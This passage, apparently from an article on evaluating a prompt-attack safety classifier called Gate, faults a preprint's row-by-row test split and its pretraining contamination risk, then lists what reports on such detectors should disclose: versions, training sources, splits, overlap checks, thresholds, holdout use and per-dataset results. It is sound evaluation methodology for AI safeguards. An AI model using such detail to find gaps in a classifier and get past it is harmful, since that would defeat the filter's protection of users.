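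The preprint is more open than most vendors' claims, and it lists the row-by-row split and the risk from pretraining among its limitations. Its main result is a reasonable estimate of how Gate would do on more prompts from these 16 datasets, including whatever copies they contain, but not of how it would do on a new customer's traffic.

### What a report has to include

Outsiders could have settled several of these questions with a few more numbers. A report on a safety classifier should give:

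- the exact version of the detector, its input template, length limit and threshold, and whether customers receive the same version;
- every training source by name, including the underlying language model and the date its training data ends, with keyed digests of private data where the developer agrees to an exchange;
- the task, the labelling rules and a few examples from each class, so that readers can spot a mismatch like the one in GuardNet's test;
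- the source and date of each part of the test set, with the number of prompts, distinct texts and groups of related prompts;
- the unit of the split (rows, groups or whole datasets) and, if there was more than one split, the score under each;
- the overlap found, with the normalisation recipe, search method, cut-offs and results of a positive control;
- the data used to set the threshold, and the number of versions the developer compared on the test set;
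- the dates of the freeze and the test, the digest of the manifest, the name of whoever held the holdout and the number of times anyone used it;
- the counts of flagged, passed and unreadable results for attacks and benign prompts separately, by dataset, with intervals;
- for any comparison, what each detector is known to have trained on and its verdict on every prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which the detectors disagreed;
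- any exclusions, relabelling or reruns after the first result, with the score before and after;
- a way for outsiders to run their own prompts through the tested version.
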